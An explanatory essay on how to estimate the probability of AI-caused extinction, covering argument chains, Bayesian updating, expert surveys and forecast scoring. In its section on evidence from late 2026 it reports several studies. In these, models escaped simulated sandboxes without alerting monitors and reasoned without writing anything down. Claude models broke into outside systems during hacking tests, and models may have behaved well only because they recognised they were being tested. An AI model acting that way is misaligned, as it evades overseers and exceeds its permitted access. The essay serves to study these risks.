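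In the other two stories, extremely powerful AI exists. In "alignment", its goals give it no reason to destroy people. The AI wouldn't have to care about people, but an indifferent one might still compete with them for resources or resist their control. A harmless AI also might not satisfy its developers. If it left Earth to explore space and never bothered anyone again, they would go back to work on one they could use.

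In "oversight", some AI systems have reasons to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. But overseers and off switches sometimes fail, and small risks add up. With a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Cappelen and his co-authors consider a period of a few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. An AI government that left people free in their private lives would not count. Their figures are therefore not a substitute for Hubinger's estimate of extinction within a decade, or even for Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. A technical plateau that lasted until 2100 would make Carlsmith's first premise false but might not change their answer.

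To calculate the risk, they treat the four stories as layers of protection. Each layer gets a probability of saving humanity if the earlier ones have failed, and destruction requires all four to fail. They work through several imaginary people's views:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
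| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For example, the "alignment fan" calculates 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. That person gives alignment a 50 percent chance of working and sees a good chance of catching the failures, but still ends up close to 25 percent. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine at each of the four layers, so their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

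The method doesn't show which row is right. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is overconfident and that a reasonable estimate is at least 5 percent. They note that if there is an 80 percent chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75 percent chance of succeeding to keep the risk below 5 percent. This is a useful challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk without saying why humanity would survive. But 80 and 75 percent aren't absurd, particularly for someone thinking about this century, so the argument doesn't rule out lower estimates.

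### Problems with multiplying steps

The structure of a question can determine the answer before anyone considers the evidence, because people are often reluctant to give a probability near 0 or 100 percent when they know little about a question. If someone answers 50 percent to each of Carlsmith's six premises, the resulting chance of doom is 1.6 percent. The same answer for each of the four survival stories gives 6.25 percent, only because there are fewer of them. If four things all had to go right for humanity to survive, 50 percent for each would give a 94 percent chance of doom.

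Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is again about 5 percent. He acknowledged that this is only a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. His better reply is that an overall guess has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many separate things have to happen. Readers who believe the whole story of *AI 2027* because they find every step convincing make that mistake. It is sensible to make the estimate both ways and look for the reason if the results differ.

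Steps can also depend on one another. Suppose there are even odds that AI is hard to control or easy to control. If it's hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80 percent chance, and if it's easy, each has a 20 percent chance. On average every step has a 50 percent chance, so someone who ignores the connection between them will calculate 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

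0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26,

or 26 percent, because the same hidden fact makes all three steps likely or unlikely together.

Conditional probabilities are meant to account for dependence between the steps, and multiplying them is correct if people condition on the earlier steps, but that is hard to do. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world in which developers have already released power-seeking systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who imagines today's world instead will probably give too low a figure. Dependence can also reduce the risk, because a disaster on that scale would frighten governments and make a ban more likely.

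Omissions bias the two methods in opposite directions. Carlsmith leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as a developer releasing a dangerous system by accident or building one out of curiosity, so he treats his product as a minimum and would add a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios. He does not count catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. If Cappelen and colleagues have left out a way to survive, their figure is too high. They mention one odd possibility, a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems, and suggest adding a fifth layer for anything that doesn't fit the other four. If that layer had a 20 percent chance of working, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25 percent to 5 percent.

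Finally, a single number hides how unsure its author is, whereas a range makes this clear. Carlsmith's work can be summarized as "about 5 percent" or as "somewhere between 1 and 40 percent, depending on the inputs", but the first sounds much firmer. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each survival story between a 5 and a 25 percent chance. The chance of destruction is then between 32 and 81 percent. (They give the lower end as 24 percent, an arithmetical error.) A range this wide may be disappointing, but it is honest about the uncertainty, and readers can see from the premises which facts would narrow it.

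### How evidence should change the number

Even a rough estimate of such a risk should change when new evidence arrives, though some people doubt that anyone can make a reliable one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A 25 percent chance of doom means odds of 1 to 3.

A 25 percent estimate can be pictured as 100 equally likely futures, 25 of which end in doom. If a piece of evidence turns up in 20 of those 25 futures (80 percent) and in 30 of the other 75 (40 percent), anyone who sees it must be in one of these 50 futures, 20 of which end in doom. The estimate should therefore rise from 25 to 40 percent. The evidence is twice as likely to turn up if doom is coming, so the odds of doom double from 1:3 to 2:3.

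A 25 percent estimate corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. If new evidence is half as probable under doom as it is otherwise, the odds become 0.5 to 3, or 1 to 6, and the estimate falls to one in seven, about 14 percent. Evidence that is equally probable either way should not change the estimate, however frightening or comforting it is.

The same rule shows how little we can conclude from the absence of a disaster so far. The essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* criticises the habit of dismissing a warning because earlier ones did not come true. One of its examples compares two theories about Vladimir Putin. Under the first, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2 percent chance of provoking a nuclear strike, while under the second it has no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike lower the probability of the first only from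 50 to 48.5 percent. If the first theory had started at 25 percent, it would fall to about 24. A long quiet period is much stronger evidence against a dangerous theory if that theory predicted trouble early.

People can also check whether they are revising consistently. Carlsmith explained in a later essay that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their credence will one day double. Suppose someone's estimate is 10 percent, but she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will later be 20. Her expected future estimate is at least 0.6 × 20, or 12 percent, so she should have raised it already. Carlsmith's own estimate at least roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022. One such rise is not a sign of a mistake, but someone who becomes more worried every year should suspect that they keep failing to account for something foreseeable.

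### Reading the evidence of late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the danger from the company's own models. Its section on misalignment is also a chain of argument, but it expresses likelihoods in words instead of numbers. For example, it describes strong hidden capabilities in the models as "unlikely" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed as "very unlikely".

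In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

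These findings should greatly reassure someone who feared a catastrophe from the models of July 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about the next few decades. Current models would probably be too weak to cause a disaster whether or not one comes later, so the finding of low current risk hardly changes a long-term estimate. The weak case against misalignment seems to justify a modest increase. It is somewhat more likely if disaster is coming, because developers are then more likely to be relying on methods that don't work, but a young field could also have inadequate methods now and better ones in time.

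AISI's December findings bear more directly on Carlsmith's third premise and on the survival story based on oversight. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a monitor, often another AI model, could catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

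The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous best was for problems that would take about six. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can't detect reasoning that the model never writes down. In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models.

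These results are more likely in futures where humans lose control than in futures where oversight keeps working, so they should raise the estimate. But AISI had predicted in May that oversight would get harder unless developers took effective action. A reader who agreed with that prediction had already included most of this decline in their estimate, and learns mainly how fast it happened.

Some of the evidence suggests a lower risk. Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64 percent of its test runs. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 percent of all runs there, even though it was explicitly told to try and its safeguards were turned off. Monitors also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

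After discovering that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. It reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. The search result lowers the estimate somewhat, because widespread and obvious misbehaviour would probably have produced more cases.

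Treating each of these publications as new evidence would be a mistake. If two independent findings are each twice as probable if doom is coming as if it isn't, together they raise a 25 percent estimate to 57 percent. If the second is only another account of the first, the estimate should rise to 40 percent and stay there. AISI mentions the Mythos 5 incident to explain why oversight matters, so anyone who has already counted that incident shouldn't count it again when they read the December findings.

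In replays of AISI's hacking exercise, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models had better training or were more aware that they were being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) anticipated this problem. Its version of Carlsmith's argument includes the condition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

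Suppose two readers both start at 25 percent and agree that a safe model has a 90 percent chance of behaving well in the test. The first thinks dangerous models rarely recognise a test, and gives them a 30 percent chance of behaving well. A good result is then a third as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so her estimate falls to 10 percent. The second thinks dangerous models usually recognise a test, and gives them an 80 percent chance of behaving well, so his estimate falls only to 23 percent. Both calculations are correct. To settle their disagreement, the readers would need to find out how well models recognise tests, which they couldn't learn from another good test result.

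The search of 481 million transcripts raises a similar question, because Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first scan had picked out. Readers who suspect that Claude would overlook another Claude's misconduct will find the result less reassuring than readers who trust Claude.

How a reader should revise an estimate also depends on what they expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Anthropic's admissions of safety mistakes as moderately good news because he had expected mistakes at least as bad. The mistakes included running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A reader who had assumed that Anthropic made no such mistakes should become more worried on learning the same facts.

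Sometimes people haven't seen the same facts. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators private data, then removed from the public version most of the evidence they had found most informative. Seeing that evidence did not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

People who agree completely about the evidence would still have different estimates if they started far apart. A finding that is twice as likely in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it doesn't moves one person from 25 to 40 percent and another from 1 to about 2 percent. The second person would need about five independent findings of that strength to reach 25 percent.

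## Surveys and forecasting panels

The median estimate in surveys (the middle answer when all are put in order) ranges from 0.12 percent to 25 percent, depending on the group and the question. Part of that difference is real disagreement about AI. The rest comes from who was asked, how the question was worded and even the format in which people wrote their answers.

### Who answers

The 25 percent estimate is the median from a February 2026 survey of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, who filled it in before the Summit on Existential Security. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The mean was higher, at 34 percent, because nine people answered 70 percent or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and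 nobody answered below 5 or above 95.

At least two attendees separated extinction from disempowerment. One put extinction alone below 10 percent. Another thought full extinction "fairly hard" and said most of their probability came from knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The organisers didn't ask everyone for a separate extinction figure, so there is no median for it.

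In the online discussion of the results, one critic also complained that the organisers had invited people to the summit partly because they already shared a set of views, told them to read memos arguing for those views, polled them, and then presented the answers as what the field's leaders think. The critic guessed that this set of views made up about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk. The organisers agreed that an event about existential risk attracts people who take it seriously, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter pointed out that people who expect human-level AI to be very far off seldom become AI safety leaders.

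Who is invited to a panel affects its estimate more than the memos do. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 5 percent and the other 100 put it at 40 percent. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in ten of the second attend a safety conference, nine people there will say 5 percent and ten will say 40 percent. The median estimate at the conference will be 40 percent, compared with 5 percent among all the researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

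A broader sample gives a lower median. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. In October 2023 it invited everyone it could contact who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of the roughly 20,000 people invited, 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that their median estimate for the chance of extinction or something comparable was 5 percent on most versions of the question.

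AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey makes a good case that the result doesn't come from worried researchers being keener to reply. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the group paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on AI risk.

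Some response bias remains. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also responded less often, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was higher. A representative sample might therefore have been more worried or less worried.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals, recruited mostly from authors at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to most arguments that AI could take over. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such concepts,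 but it is hard to tell whether learning the arguments makes people more concerned or whether concerned people are more likely to learn them.

People may become worried once they understand the arguments, or people who are already worried may read about them while those who find the subject silly never do. Field's survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and about nine in ten of the 1,090 people he emailed didn't respond. In the AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of other researchers. This suggests that familiarity has a fairly small effect among ordinary researchers, though someone can think a lot about the subject without knowing the technical arguments.

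### What the question asks

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving three random groups of respondents different versions of its question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question about the long-run effect of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

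| Event in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of such AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

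The second event received higher estimates, even though it is a special case of the first and so can't be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and part of the difference may be chance. But the conjunction fallacy would produce such a difference, because mentioning a loss of control gives the extinction a cause and makes it seem more likely, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in 1983.

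The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent also reflects only a small shift in answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median is 5 percent when 47 percent of respondents say 10 or more, and 10 percent when 51 percent do. A shift of four people in every hundred is therefore enough to change the figure a journalist could honestly report from 5 to 10 percent. The means are much closer together, but a minority of very high answers pulls them up. As a result, "the average AI researcher puts the risk at 16 percent" and "the typical AI researcher puts it at 5 percent" can both be true.

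The mean of only 9 percent in the last row is the most puzzling result. The event is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that somebody builds the advanced AI, which should if anything raise the probability. The question's format probably explains much of this. Unlike a question about extinction alone, it made respondents divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", so anyone who put 40 percent on the worst had only 60 percent left for the other four.

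Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the 50 percent date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before answering about all occupations, researchers had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away. If a change like that can move a date by 69 years, a difference of 5 percentage points between two surveys of extinction risk is too small to support a theory.

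None of the versions separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts chose the wider event to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. It acknowledges that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the probability, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The median estimate of the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes has been 5 percent in every published round since 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. Both fell in the year after ChatGPT appeared, even though researchers now expected machines to have a 50 percent chance of doing every task by 2047 rather than 2060. At the 2026 summit, by contrast, people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to see a higher risk, though the correlation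 was weak (−0.25).

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon", so people still quote the 2023 figures. Those answers are three years old and were given before AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests.

### Asking without a number

An open question can measure worry about extinction without prompting it. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers in 92 countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the loss of jobs (7.1). Hype was also more common than existential risk, at 5.1 percent. The team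 counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, so a generous definition of existential worry might raise the total to about 7 percent.

The sample was larger than AI Impacts' but harder to judge. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, offered no payment, and kept 4,260 completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts, in criticising the survey, gives a rate of 4 percent, which counts only the 4,260 usable responses. AI Impacts' rate of 15 percent for its own survey counts everyone who entered any answer, so the fair comparison is with 7.6 percent, which is about half as high.

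RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a short account by the London team, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because anyone who names one worry has to leave out the others. A person who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and a 95 percent chance of flooding elections with lies may well name the lies and still worry about extinction.

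The 2023 survey shows the same thing within one group of researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them how much concern each of 11 possible problems over the next 30 years deserved. The spread of false information came top, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh. But 70 percent of respondents to another question wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and the median researcher gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. So the London finding is good evidence that few AI researchers regard extinction as the main problem with AI, but poor evidence of how probable they think it is.

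O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that sociologists have found the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but defends collecting them because the survey disproved the claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and because any policy on AI relies on guesses about the future whether or not someone writes them down. Both points are reasonable, but they justify using the survey to show that concern is widespread, not to choose between 5 and 10 percent.

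Researchers can also sound less worried in words than in numbers. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 36 percent of the 327 respondents agreed. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and it would be odd to give something 5 percent and call it implausible. The two surveys don't strictly conflict, because they reached different people and the first asked only about this century. But some people who would answer "no" to a question in words probably give a 5 percent chance when asked for a percentage.

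Surveys have also asked AI researchers about the pace of development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 percent chose the current speed, and 39 percent chose faster progress. The difference between the surveys may not reflect a large shift towards caution, because the 2023 respondents had no option to stop and were asked what would make them feel optimistic, not what anyone should do. Majority support for slowing or stopping also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. Some may want to protect jobs,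 and others may put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and consider that far too high.

### Percentages and odds

Changing the form of the answer had the largest effect. In work connected with a forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues first gave a group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. AI Impacts notes that these respondents gave probabilities almost a million times lower. A millionfold drop would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

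Survey respondents may write "5 percent" to mean "very unlikely" because they are thinking in whole numbers between 0 and 100. If so, the AI Impacts medians would be much higher than the risk researchers actually believe in.

AI Impacts reasonably replies that someone who meant one in a million, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10 percent or more, and it's hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny fraction of a percent. People who have thought hard about AI risk have presumably dealt with other small probabilities, yet their estimates are no lower.

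This is a better defence of the survey of researchers than of percentages in general. The lightning example could easily have pushed people towards tiny numbers, just as a box for a percentage may push them towards large ones, and nobody knows which format gets closer to what they believe. Perhaps many of them had no settled belief to report. When someone has never considered the question, a millionfold difference suggests that the answer depends mostly on the format.

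### Forecasters and experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. To improve on one-off answers, the institute had participants exchange arguments and let them revise their estimates. It counted a fall in the human population to fewer than 5,000 as extinction.

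| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

The intervals show how uncertain the small samples make each median, but individual answers varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the lowest 5 percent of estimates from superforecasters and domain experts combined were below about one in a million, and the highest 5 percent were above 37 percent.

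This tournament's question covered extinction but not disempowerment, and its medians are all far below 25 percent. Even the general existential risk experts, whose work is closest to that of the summit's attendees, gave a median below 5 percent. Some of the gap must come from the narrower event, and some from the four years between the two studies, when AI improved a great deal. The respondents also differed. No one can say how much each difference contributes without asking the same people both questions.

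The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts know more about the technology, but superforecasters have better records on short-range questions and less reason to think their own field is the most important. When the institute later scored the tournament's short-range forecasts, neither group was clearly more accurate.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Half were AI experts who were concerned about the technology, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither group moved far towards the other. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

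The disagreement was therefore more than a misunderstanding that a few conversations could clear up. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

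The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These forecasts cover a broader set of harms, as well as a longer period, than the sceptics' 0.12 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Even so, the 30 percent figure suggests that many of the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well. They expected powerful AI to take longer, or thought people would have time to respond before it killed everyone.

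The most recent large set of expert forecasts is from the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. It asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
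|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are estimates of catastrophe, but they also set an upper limit on the probability of extinction. Any extinction caused by AI would count as a catastrophe under the institute's definition, because everyone alive at the start of the final five years would be dead by the end. To be consistent, the median LEAP expert would have to put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at no more than 10 percent even if progress is rapid, and would probably put it well below that, since most imaginable disasters that kill a tenth of humanity leave survivors.

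Disempowerment has no such limit. If AI systems took permanent control without killing many people, that would count under the summit's question but not under LEAP's. If a plague killed a billion people and humanity then recovered, only LEAP's question would cover it. An expert could consistently answer 10 percent to the first question and 25 percent to the second.

Deadlines and thresholds make just as much difference within LEAP. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the general public gave a lower estimate of 35 percent. The same experts gave only a 1 to 5 percent chance of a death toll of 10 percent of humanity by that date, depending on the speed of progress. Some of them thought smaller disasters would act as warnings and lead governments to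 step in before anything that large could happen, which was also Carlsmith's reason for optimism.

Rapid progress raised the experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 fivefold. Optimists and pessimists gave the same reason in their written explanations, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 percent. Combining the experts' estimates into a single figure would require a probability of rapid progress, which the panel's published forecasts of vote shares don't supply.

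The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who work in national security and compared the risk they expected from AI with the risk they would accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years.

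The idea of comparing an estimated risk with an acceptable one came from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and then help decide whether to go ahead. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, found that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That majority could include someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and would accept 1 percent, and someone who puts it at 40 percent and would accept 30 percent.

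## How far the estimates can be trusted and how to combine them

Surveys measure what people believe about the risk from AI, not whether those beliefs are well founded. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no estimate of this risk is justified well enough for governments to act on. A government that acts on a forecast may restrict what people can do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes those people an explanation, which it can't give if the forecaster can't justify the number. They don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts.

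### Past cases, theory and judgement

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Somebody has to decide which drivers count as similar, but for car accidents that choice might change the answer by only about a fifth. The choice matters more in politics. When Greece seemed close to leaving the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, pointed out that one could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

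People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps us judge whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger, so they can estimate the frequency of larger ones that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Carlsmith's argument has the form of a deduction from six premises, but its result is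 still a judgement because he had to judge the probability of each premise.

That leaves only personal judgement, which Hinton called "gut feeling", according to Axios. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the written explanations from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models of how a disaster would happen. The answers varied accordingly, with a quarter of the AI experts putting the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more and another quarter putting it at 0.25 percent or less.

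### Calibration and scoring

A judgement that nobody can explain may still deserve trust if the person making it has a good record. One test of that record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Suppose a team of expert forecasters puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 percent. The team can't rerun the presidency 100 times, but events it rates at 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time. An oil trader who acted on the team's numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities, but they doubt that anyone has shown good calibration on a question like extinction.

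Forecasting tournaments often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability a person gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A single score depends heavily on luck, so tournaments average the scores from many questions. The formula also rewards honesty. A person who believes that an event has a 5 percent chance can expect a score of 0.0475 by saying so, but 0.0875 by saying 25 percent.

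Forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if people survive, in which case the answer is no. A forecast of 25 percent would then score 0.0625, a forecast of 3 percent would score 0.0009, and a forecast of zero would get a perfect score. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score whenever anyone can check, however large the risk really was.

Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that humanity's survival to 2100 would also do little to show whether the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent or the superforecasters' 0.4 percent had been right.

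Narayanan and Kapoor add that little can be learned from an ordinary forecasting record about how someone handles very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1 percent, so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

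That number exaggerates the difficulty, because much of it comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. A forecaster's record would reveal inflated small probabilities much sooner if it included enough questions about rare events. If someone correctly gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5 percent chance that none will.

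It is much harder to know whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections would convince few people that aliens will land within a year. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also notes that experts write tournament questions to have clear answers, whereas real problems are messier.

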